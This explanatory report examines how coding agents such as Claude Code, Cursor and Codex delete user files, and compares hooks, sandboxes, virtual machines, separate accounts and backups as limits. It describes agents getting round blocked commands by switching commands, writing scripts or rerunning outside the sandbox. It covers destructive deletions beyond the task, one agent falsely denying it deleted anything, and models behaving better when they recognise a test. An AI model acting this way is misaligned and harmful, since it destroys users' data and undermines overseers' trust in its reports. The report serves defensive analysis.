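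A blocked agent may also look for another way to delete the files. Cursor's agents on Windows switched from `Remove-Item` to `rmdir` when the first command failed, and an agent that can't use `rm` could write a Python script instead. Blocking the first command would then have led the agent to use one that the rule doesn't cover.

### Checks that run before a command

A hook is a program, usually written by the user, that the agent program runs at a set moment, such as before each command. Claude Code gives the hook the command and the working directory, and the hook can block the command. This lets the hook check where a path leads, which a text rule cannot do. For the third test command, the hook would combine `../thesis` with the working directory to get `/home/ana/work/thesis`, and block the delete because that folder is outside `shop`.

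*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experimental agent with a built-in check that resolves each path, including any symbolic links, and rejects paths that lead outside the project. The model receives the error as an ordinary result, so it can correct the path and continue.

This is simple for a file tool, which receives the path separately. For a shell command, the hook has to find the paths in the text before the shell expands them. It can easily replace the tilde in the first test command. In the second, it may not have the value of `OUT`, so the safe choice is to block any delete that contains an unknown variable. In the fourth, the hook receives only the name of a script, so it would have to analyze the script or block all scripts, which coding agents run all the time.

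Hooks can also crash, and in Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, the action being checked could then go ahead. On 3 November 2026, Anthropic added an option, `onFailure: "block"`, that stops the action instead, but developers have to turn it on.

### Operating-system sandboxes

A sandbox checks each change to the disk while a command runs. Anthropic contrasts this with permission rules, which Claude Code evaluates from the command's text before running it. The sandbox still applies if a command "does more than its name suggests".

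With a sandbox on, the fourth test command would run as follows:

1. The agent program starts Python with permission to write only in `shop` and a temporary folder. Any program that the script starts has the same restriction.
2. The script follows the link and asks the operating system to delete `/home/ana/photos/june.jpg`.
3. Ana's account has permission to delete the photo, but the sandbox does not allow it, so the operating system refuses.
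4. The script gets an error, and the photo stays where it is.

This check depends only on the file's real location, however the model wrote the command.

On macOS, Claude Code and Cursor both use the built-in sandbox, Seatbelt. Haugland and two colleagues at Cursor explain in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* (2026) that Apple introduced Seatbelt in 2007 and deprecated it in 2016, but that major programs such as Chrome still rely on it. On Linux, Claude Code uses bubblewrap, which gives a command its own view of the file system, in which everything outside the permitted folders is read-only. Cursor instead uses Landlock, a Linux kernel feature that restricts which files a process can reach, together with seccomp, which blocks unsafe requests to the kernel.

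The sandbox does not protect most of the project's files from these commands. When the operating system refuses to delete one file, `rm -rf` moves on to the next. The first test command would fail to delete the photos and the thesis, then reach the project in `work/shop` inside the home directory and delete almost everything there. The second would do the same, starting from the root. Claude Code's sandbox protects only a few files inside the project, such as its own settings and Git's `hooks` folder.

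### Containers, virtual machines and Docker's claim

A container gives programs a separate file system but uses the host computer's kernel, while a virtual machine runs its own operating system. In both, the user chooses which host folders to share. If ana shares only `shop`, her thesis and photos do not exist inside the container or virtual machine, so `../thesis` and the link to the photos point to nothing.

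Windows junctions need more care. With some methods of sharing a folder, including ordinary Windows network sharing, the host follows the junction, so a delete inside the virtual machine could still reach the folder the junction points to. Copying the project into the virtual machine avoids this.

Docker sells a product of this type, Docker Sandboxes, which runs the agent in a small virtual machine. Docker claims that the product makes the destructive command "architecturally impossible". In its example, the December 2025 command wipes the workspace but leaves the host's home directory intact. The claim is correct for files outside the shared folders, as it would be for any virtual machine set up the same way.

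The claim does not cover the project. Docker makes the workspace the agent's home directory, so deleting `~/` deletes the project files. Docker says the user can discard the sandbox and start again, because the workspace is reproducible from the source repository. But the user can't recover uncommitted changes this way, or a repository with no copy elsewhere. If the workspace is ana's real project folder, shared with write access, the files also disappear from her own disk, and discarding the sandbox won't restore them.

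Every additional folder the user shares with the agent is exposed too. According to a May 2026 Anthropic overview quoted by Willison (2026), Claude Cowork runs in a full virtual machine on macOS and Windows. Cowork deleted Nick Davidov's family photographs after he asked it to organise his wife's desktop. If Cowork already ran in a virtual machine at that time, this did not protect the photographs, because the task required access to the folder that contained them.

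Sharing a folder with an agent as read-only prevents the agent from deleting files in it. In Docker's product, adding `:ro` to a folder's path makes deletes there fail, whatever command the agent uses. Docker also refuses by default to share folders that commonly hold passwords and keys, such as `~/.ssh`.

### A separate user account

Ana could create a second account called `agent` and run the coding agent from it. If she gives the new account access only to `shop`, the operating system will block the agent from deleting her thesis or photos. In the first test command, `~/` would expand to `/home/agent`, which contains little of value. The second command would still empty `shop`.

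A separate account needs no special software and also works on Windows, but setting the permissions takes some effort. Ana has to let both accounts write in the project, and files created by one account may be read-only for the other. On Windows, the default permissions on a second drive often let any signed-in user change files there. Several of the reported losses were on D: and F: drives, which a separate account would not have protected unless the owner had also tightened those permissions.

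### Snapshots and backups

A file-system snapshot records the state of a disk or folder at one moment. The file system keeps the data the snapshot refers to, so deleting the files doesn't free the space, and TRIM doesn't clear it. Removing a snapshot usually requires administrator rights, which an ordinary `rm -rf` doesn't have. But the snapshot is on the same disk, so it's lost if the disk fails.

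An off-machine backup also survives the loss of the disk. The copy has to be out of the agent's reach, unlike the attached backup drive that the Steam script emptied. A synchronised folder is a weaker backup because it normally copies deletions too. Only iCloud's retention period saved Davidov's photographs, between 15,000 and 27,000 files according to Docker.

Docker suggests running clean-up tasks in a Git worktree, a second working folder for the same repository. This keeps the agent away from unsaved changes in the main folder, but the two folders share one Git history. Anthropic notes that its sandbox lets commands in a worktree write to the main repository's `.git` folder, because `git commit` needs to. An agent working in the worktree could still damage the shared history.

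In *Critical incident*, Cursor's staff advised the user to keep work in Git and to back up the Documents folder separately. The separate backup covers personal files, which usually aren't in Git.

### The four commands compared

Each row of the table below describes one limit on its own. The sandbox row is for a setup in which the agent cannot rerun a blocked command outside the sandbox.

| Limit | Stray `~/` | Empty `OUT` | `../thesis` | Script through links |
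|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the model | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail |
| Rule that blocks every `rm` | stopped | stopped | stopped | not stopped |
| Hook that resolves paths | stopped | stopped, if it blocks unknown variables | stopped | not stopped |
| Operating-system sandbox | other files safe, project lost | other files safe, project lost | stopped | photos safe |
| Container or virtual machine sharing only `shop` | other files safe, project lost if it is the home directory | other files safe, project lost | stopped | photos safe, except through some junctions |
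| Separate account | ana's files safe | other files safe, project lost | stopped | photos safe |
| Snapshot or off-machine backup | recoverable | recoverable | recoverable | recoverable |

Rules and hooks stop a command before it deletes anything, so they can protect the project as well, but only from commands they recognise. The sandbox, the virtual machine and the separate account work without recognising the command, so they also protect the photos from the script. However, they allow every deletion inside the project, including unwanted ones. A hook and a sandbox together therefore cover more than either alone. Of the protections in the table, only a backup helps if a script deletes the wrong files within the project.

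Whether a sandbox stops the script depends on where the links lead. If the live files in the September 2026 case were in a folder the agent was allowed to change, a sandbox would have let the script delete them.

### What Claude Code and Cursor turn on

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, according to Anthropic. The user turns it on with the `/sandbox` command. If it can't start, for example because bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code runs commands without it unless the user has set `sandbox.failIfUnavailable`.

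Even with the sandbox on, Claude may ask to rerun a failed command outside it. In Manual mode the user is asked to approve the command, in auto mode the classifier decides, and in bypass mode the command runs without a prompt. A rule that allows `rm` also approves the second attempt. So if `rm -rf ~/photos` fails in the sandbox, a user in bypass mode could still lose the photos. Setting `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to `false` prevents Claude from rerunning commands outside the sandbox, except for those the user has excluded from it.

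The sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start. Claude Code's file tools follow permission rules instead. Hooks run with the user's full access, as do processes started by mods, which are plugins that run their own code inside Claude Code. According to Anthropic, mods that Claude writes have turned on without a confirmation prompt in auto and bypass modes since 9 November 2026. Anthropic considers the shell sandbox insufficient on its own for unattended work and advises users to run all of Claude Code in a container or virtual machine.

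A user can test the sandbox by asking Claude to run `touch ~/sandbox-probe`, which should fail. Typing the command at Claude Code's `!` prompt is not a reliable test, because commands typed there usually run outside the sandbox.

Cursor's Auto-review uses a sandbox by default where one is available. If a command fails because of the sandbox's limits, the agent can run it again outside the sandbox once the classifier approves. On Linux, the sandbox needs kernel 6.2 or later. On older kernels, Cursor asks for approval instead, according to a July 2026 version of its documentation. In February 2026, before Auto-review existed, Haugland reported that a third of requests on supported systems ran in the sandbox.

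### Sandboxing on Windows

Cursor's staff told the user in *Critical incident* that Windows had no equivalent of Seatbelt, but other statements from the company were more optimistic. Haugland wrote that on Windows, Cursor ran its Linux sandbox inside WSL2 because Windows' own sandboxing tools suited web browsers better than programming work. In May 2026, Cursor's *Terminal* still advertised "safe sandbox execution on macOS, Linux, and Windows", with WSL2 required on Windows.

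Later answers from staff support the first statement. In *Sandboxed shell commands return no exit status*, a user's commands produced no output on a June 2026 version. Staff explained that Cursor did not support the sandbox for shell commands on Windows and that newer versions hid the option. In *Agent Shell fails in Agents Window but succeeds in IDE mode on Windows*, which concerned version 3.12.17, staff added that the Windows sandbox worked only as a network filter, "with no filesystem isolation". A network filter does not stop an agent from deleting files.

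As of October 2026, Claude Code also runs commands without a sandbox on native Windows, and Anthropic directs Windows users to WSL2, a container or a virtual machine.

WSL2 alone doesn't protect Windows files. It normally makes the Windows drives available under `/mnt`, so `rm -rf /*` can delete files on C: as well as Linux files. Claude Code's sandbox blocks those deletions, but a command in WSL2 can start a Windows program such as `cmd.exe`, which then runs outside the sandbox. Anthropic says that blocking this requires an optional seccomp filter, which the user has to install separately.

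In June 2026, Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) announced an early preview of Microsoft Execution Containers, a toolkit with which developers set limits for an agent and Windows enforces them. OpenAI already supplies a native Windows sandbox without this toolkit, for Codex in PowerShell, and applies it automatically in the default permissions mode. The staff's statement is therefore still accurate for Cursor, but not for coding agents on Windows in general.

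### What the limits cost

Sandboxes block some legitimate work. Anthropic's known problems include Docker's own commands, most database connections, and, on a Mac, Git connections over SSH. Commands such as `git merge` can fail when they need to replace a protected file. In *AI shell now sandboxed, can't run real git/PowerShell?*, a Windows user found that Cursor's agent could no longer push to a remote repository. Cursor's staff replied that this was expected, since the sandbox can block access to the user's credentials.

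The usual remedy is to exclude a command from the sandbox, which gives it the user's full access again. Anthropic warns that if the exclusion covers a script in the project, Claude can edit the script and then run it outside the sandbox. If a tool only needs to write to one more folder, allowing that is safer.

Haugland describes sandboxed agents running the same blocked command repeatedly until Cursor began including the reason for the failure in the result. One benefit of sandboxing was that agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, by Cursor's own measurement.

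A sandbox needs no extra software on a Mac. On Linux, Claude Code needs bubblewrap and a second package, and Ubuntu 24.04 and later may also need a change to their security settings. Containers and virtual machines take more work to set up. Haugland's team rejected both for Cursor on the Mac because containers run only Linux programs, and virtual machines started too slowly and used too much memory.

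Turning on the sandbox can also weaken the protection of the project itself. In Claude Code's auto-allow mode, sandboxed commands run without a prompt even if the user has chosen Manual mode. The check on critical paths still covers deleting the whole `shop` directory, but the agent could delete `shop/src` without asking ana first.

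## What the user reports establish, and how often this happens

Almost everything the public knows about these deletions comes from people who lost files and posted about it. Some posts include the command, while others rely on the user's memory or on an explanation the agent wrote afterwards. News sites and incident databases repeat these accounts.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
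|---|---|---|
| Log of the command and its output | Which command ran, and often when | Why the model wrote it, and often whether anyone approved it |
| The owner's reconstruction | What the owner asked for and what is missing | Which command caused the loss |
| The agent's explanation afterwards | Little by itself, though it may point to a line in the log | The actual cause |
| Press article or database entry | That somebody made the claim | Whether the claim is true |

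For the C: drive loss of 15 June 2026, Cursor's stored conversation contains both the command and its output. For the D: drive loss of 28 July, the user also had Windows' own journal of file changes. Cursor and Windows keep these records separately, so an error in one would probably not appear in the other. The records still need interpreting, and the June user misread the command's target as `C:\` despite having its exact text.

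Good logs are scarce after the worst losses, because a command that empties the home directory usually takes Claude Code's transcripts with it.

Users know what they asked for and what they lost, but often not what happened in between. In *Cursor Potentially Deleted all of my Files*, a Mac user running a November 2025 version asked the agent to move one file out of a repository. The agent made a series of tool calls, and the files disappeared. The user could find no record in Cursor and asked staff to check the server logs. In *128 Gigs of data deleted in a flash*, a user approved a fix for a program that would not compile, then lost about 128 GB from the main drive. That user couldn't tell whether Cursor had a bug or they had accidentally given it access.

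An agent's own account is even weaker evidence. In *AI Error*, a user lost the contents of a 756 GB drive, including 25 years of photographs and videos, while the agent was clearing an app's unnecessary files. The user had approved the command because the agent described it as deleting `node_modules`, the folder where JavaScript projects keep downloaded code. The agent then said it had deleted nothing, although it could no longer find any files on the drive. The model may have meant to delete only `node_modules`, as in the cases with misquoted Windows commands, but its later denial was false if the user reported it correctly.

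### The December 2025 log and Claude's reading of it

In *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, a post about a deletion in December 2025, the user describes only the request and the loss. The diagnosis is Claude's, written after it had read the log, so Willison credited the passage he quoted to Claude. Some statements in Claude's answer are much stronger than others.

| What Claude wrote | What it rests on | How far it holds |
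|---|---|---|
| The command was `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/` | A line in the user's log | Probably right, though what people quoted was Claude's copy of the line |
| `~/` is the home directory | The shell's rules | Right, and anyone can check it |
| The command "would wipe out" the Desktop, the Keychain and other folders | A deduction from the command | A prediction, not an inventory of the disk |
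| Claude Code included `~/` "accidentally" | Nothing in the command | A guess |

Claude referred to "the Claude Code instance" in the third person, so it was probably answering in a separate conversation. Even in the original conversation, it would have known little more, because a log records what the model wrote but not why. "Accidentally" is a reasonable description, since nobody had asked the agent to delete the home directory, but it doesn't show which of the possible explanations for the stray tilde is correct.

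### A vendor's findings on GPT-5.6

A vendor can compare several cases and may have records that the users lack. In July 2026, Willison (2026) quoted Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on "a handful of reports" that GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Sottiaux said this happened most often when users ran Codex in full access mode, without the sandbox or automatic review. The model would try to override the `HOME` variable in order to define a temporary directory, and then delete `HOME` by mistake. On ana's computer the sequence could look like this:

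```
export HOME=/tmp/shop-test     # in one command
rm -rf "$HOME"                 # in a later command, run in a new shell
```

The new shell starts with the usual value of `HOME`, so the second line deletes `/home/ana`. Sottiaux did not give this much detail, and the model could have made the mistake in some other way. His account fits the loss Matt Shumer reported that month. But it is a company's account of its own product, and OpenAI had an interest in tying the losses to a mode that users turn on themselves.

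Most such reports would come from full access mode even if the model made the mistake equally often in every mode, because users have no damage to report when a sandbox blocks the delete. Although the reports show where the mistake does damage, they therefore can't be used to infer which mode it happens in most often.

### How retellings change a case

The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* misstates part of Sottiaux's explanation. It says the model "tries to overwrite a temporary directory variable ($HOME)", but `HOME` points to a temporary directory only if the model changes it.

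Entries in incident databases are often retellings too. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* covers Shumer's loss and adds that Codex was in its high-autonomy Ultra mode, but it repeats the claim that a subagent expanded `HOME` wrongly. In the OECD's AI incident monitor, the summary for *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), which is labelled as AI-generated, describes incidents that "affected users globally", while The Decoder mentions two developers who had complained in public. Both descriptions could be true, but someone who read only the OECD entry would imagine a much larger event.

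The September 2026 loss through junctions has received wider coverage. 24tv.ua's *Claude Code удалил 48 000 файлов пользователя без его согласия* is a Russian-language article based on TechRadar's report of a Reddit post. It gives a rounded figure of 7,300 for the files that should have been deleted, so its numbers don't quite add up. More importantly, it includes only one of TechRadar's two explanations, that the agent failed to recognise the junctions. The Reddit post is gone, so articles like these are now the main record of the incident, and they all rely on one person's account.

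### A parent folder emptied twice

In 2026, a Mac user reported losing the contents of the same folder twice. According to *Cursor/Claude Code deleted my entire Documents folder on macOS*, the user was working "in Cursor with Claude Code" on a project when the repository disappeared, along with everything else in its parent folder. There was no warning or prompt, and the files were not in the Trash. Thinking it might be a one-off fault, the user cloned the repository into the same place and asked Cursor to help with a build problem. Shortly afterwards, the repository and the parent folder's contents disappeared again.

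The user wondered whether the new version of macOS was to blame. Cursor's staff asked which program had been running. The user's description could fit either Cursor's own agent, which works in the chat panel, or Claude Code, a separate terminal program that Cursor's safety controls don't cover. Staff also asked for the run mode and the Request ID, which identifies a session on Cursor's side. The thread contains no answers to these questions.

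Both losses happened with the same repository in the same parent folder, and the second followed a request about the build. The project's own build or clean-up script might delete the parent folder, for example through a path containing `..`, whichever agent runs it. A permission prompt for such a script, if one appeared, would not have mentioned a deletion. This is only a guess, since the user posted neither the script nor a command. An agent could equally have made the same mistake twice while working on the same problem.

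The user could test the guess by building the project in a virtual machine with nothing else on it. If Claude Code was running, its transcripts should also have survived, because it keeps them in the home directory but outside Documents.

Another Mac owner replied that something very similar had happened to them a few weeks earlier, and that they had had to set up their Mac from scratch twice. In the title of their own thread, they said the agent had issued "no specific commands". If that is right, the agent may not have been responsible, or a program it started may have done the damage without a visible delete command. They had found no solution and had cancelled their subscription, but wrote that they had liked the product.

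### Why the reports give no rate

Public reports can't establish how often these deletions happen per session, because they give only a poor estimate of the number of deletions and don't show how many sessions there were.

Counting reports misses some losses, because someone who restores everything from a backup has little reason to write a post, and someone who loses an old folder may not notice for months. It also overcounts, because one loss can appear on Reddit, in several news articles and in two databases, and some users may blame an agent for what another program did.

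Reports of dramatic losses also spread much further than reports of ordinary ones. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* notes that the December 2025 post passed 1,500 upvotes within hours, and 24tv.ua reports more than 1,400 comments in five days on the post about junctions. Those numbers measure interest in a story. People rarely post about an agent that deleted a build folder and left everything else intact.

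The number of user reports alone is not enough to work out how often agents wipe home directories. If this happened in one session in a million, a product with a million sessions a day would average one victim a day, and a forum could fill up with true accounts of something most users will never experience. The forum would look the same if the risk were a hundred times higher and only one victim in a hundred posted. An increase in reports during 2026 would be just as hard to interpret, since more people were using these tools.

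### Public tallies and the remedies beside them

Several people have tried to count incidents, usually on pages that also offer a solution. *AI Coding Safety Report 2026* (yurukusa, 2026) lists 93 incidents involving Claude Code. The largest group, with 35 incidents, involves paid allowances running out too quickly. File deletion accounts for 14 and "data loss" for another 5, but neither category is limited to files outside the project.

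yurukusa also promotes a set of safety hooks on a page that reports more than 23 cases of data loss in three days of April 2026. The page blames auto mode's classifier, which it says did not work with the newly released Opus 4.7. Some of the losses it lists, such as a deleted `~/.ssh` folder, were in the home directory. But 23 cases in three days is not a rate of accidents per session, and a new release is also when users look hardest for faults.

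Both pages include issue 49129 but describe it differently. According to the page about hooks, Claude moved files into a subfolder and then deleted the parent folder with the files inside. According to the report, Claude ran `rm -rf` to clean up a project folder. The report's shorter version leaves out the planning mistake, so readers can't see why a check on the folder's location might not have helped.

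Boucle gives a much larger number in *Claude Code Deleted 92 Images Without Asking*. Boucle's database has 640 entries, 42 of them rated critical. The entries are failures and known limitations of Claude Code's permissions and hooks, so most of them may not involve a deletion. Only one of the article's four cases is a recursive delete, and the 92 images it removed were inside the project directory. The others are discarded Git changes, a forced overwrite of a repository, and an unauthorised post on social media. Boucle calls the agent that made that post "me", and recommends its own hooks throughout the article.

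People who count these incidents and also sell or give away a remedy have little reason to remove doubtful entries. That doesn't make their counts false. They have read more bug reports than most people, and someone who has collected such cases may well want to prevent them. A milder form of the same caution applies to Zhong and colleagues, who collected 290 public reports and also propose their own file system. They used the reports to study causes, and a collection like this is better suited to that than to estimating frequency.

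### What the laboratories measure

AI companies test for destructive actions before they release a model and describe the results in its system card. For Claude Opus 4.6's card, Anthropic built a new set of tests with more than a hundred realistic coding scenarios. In some, the user gives commands that would fail or cause harm, and others put a simple task in a messy codebase. Claude Opus 4.5 graded every transcript from 1 to 10 on six qualities, including safety, which meant avoiding destructive or irreversible actions "without appropriate caution". The examples of such actions were `rm -rf` and two Git commands that can discard work.

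Opus 4.6 scored modestly better on safety than Opus 4.5. It more often checked the situation before running a command and warned users when their instructions would lose data. Adding instructions to check with the user when uncertain noticeably improved the safety score. The score is an average grade, so it does not show what share of sessions destroyed something. Anthropic's examples of the improvement involve forced overwrites, branch resets and deleted data volumes, but none involves a delete that reached the home directory.

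The same card describes incidents from Anthropic staff's own use of the model. In one, Opus 4.6 treated a process it had started as broken and stopped all of the user's processes. In another, its aggressive action in a Git repository destroyed the user's existing changes. Anthropic also ran a monitoring model over about 10% of the actions in internal Claude Code sessions and found "occasional" reckless measures, but the card gives no rate.

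OpenAI's tests focus on a different problem, which is how coding agents handle edits the user makes while they work. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), earlier Codex models were more likely to attempt something destructive when they came across such edits. During training, OpenAI therefore had a second model play a user who kept making conflicting edits, and rewarded the coding model for not reverting them. The accompanying test measures whether the model preserves the user's changes and avoids destructive actions. Thezvi's *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* reports that scores rose from 66% to 76% and then to 88%, and points out that 12% remains. That 12% is the share of failures in a test of a known weakness, so it doesn't mean that one session in eight ends in a deletion.

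OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) also has a section on the topic. Anthropic describes reckless and destructive actions as "substantially reduced" in Opus 4.8 compared with Opus 4.7. The trend was not uniform across companies or models. The Decoder writes that, according to GPT-5.6's system card, the model tends to look for alternatives and carry out destructive actions instead of asking, and that instructions to be especially persistent make this worse. How often such actions happen therefore depends partly on the instructions the agent program gives the model.

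The tasks by Wu and colleagues come closer to the accidents users describe, since the harm falls on a file the user never mentioned. But the researchers hid the harmful behavior in a tool the user asked the agent to run. The 71.6% harm rate without an approval step therefore measures how often agents cause harm through such tools, and can't be used to estimate how often they write a bad delete command unaided.

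None of these three scores separates deletes outside the project directory from other destructive actions. They also mostly measure caution, but many of the reported losses came from mistakes in writing the command. A model that always asks before discarding someone's edits could still write `rm -rf ~` to remove a stray folder, or put `\"` in a PowerShell command. The grading model might miss the second error because the command names the right folder.

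### How large a test would have to be

If an agent wipes a home directory in a fraction *p* of sessions, the chance of seeing no wipes in *n* independent sessions is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance is 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. A tester who sees no wipes in *n* sessions can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/*n*.

| Sessions without such a deletion | Rate the tester can rule out |
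|---|---|
| 100 | More than about 1 in 33 |
| 10,000 | More than about 1 in 3,300 |
| 300,000 | More than about 1 in 100,000 |

A hundred ordinary sessions would probably include no deletions outside the project directory, whether the true rate was one in a thousand or one in a million. Testers can find failures in fewer runs by writing scenarios that make them more likely, for example by putting a folder named `~` in the project. The result shows how the model handles that folder, but users would still need to know how often such folders occur to estimate the overall rate.

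In a separate audit of Opus 4.6's behaviour, Anthropic based its scores on around 100,000 queries to the model, which it acknowledges is "vastly smaller than the scale of a full deployment". Anthropic also says in the card that Opus 4.6 can often distinguish a test from real use, which may make it behave somewhat better in tests. This matters less for accidental mistakes than for deliberate choices, though a model that checks its work more carefully in a test would also make fewer mistakes there.

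Records of real use would give a better estimate of how often this happens. A company could take a random sample of sessions, count the recursive deletes whose targets were outside the opened folder, and have a person check which ones the user wanted. Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff already uses a sample of this kind. The count would still miss some cases, because a command's text doesn't always show what it deleted.
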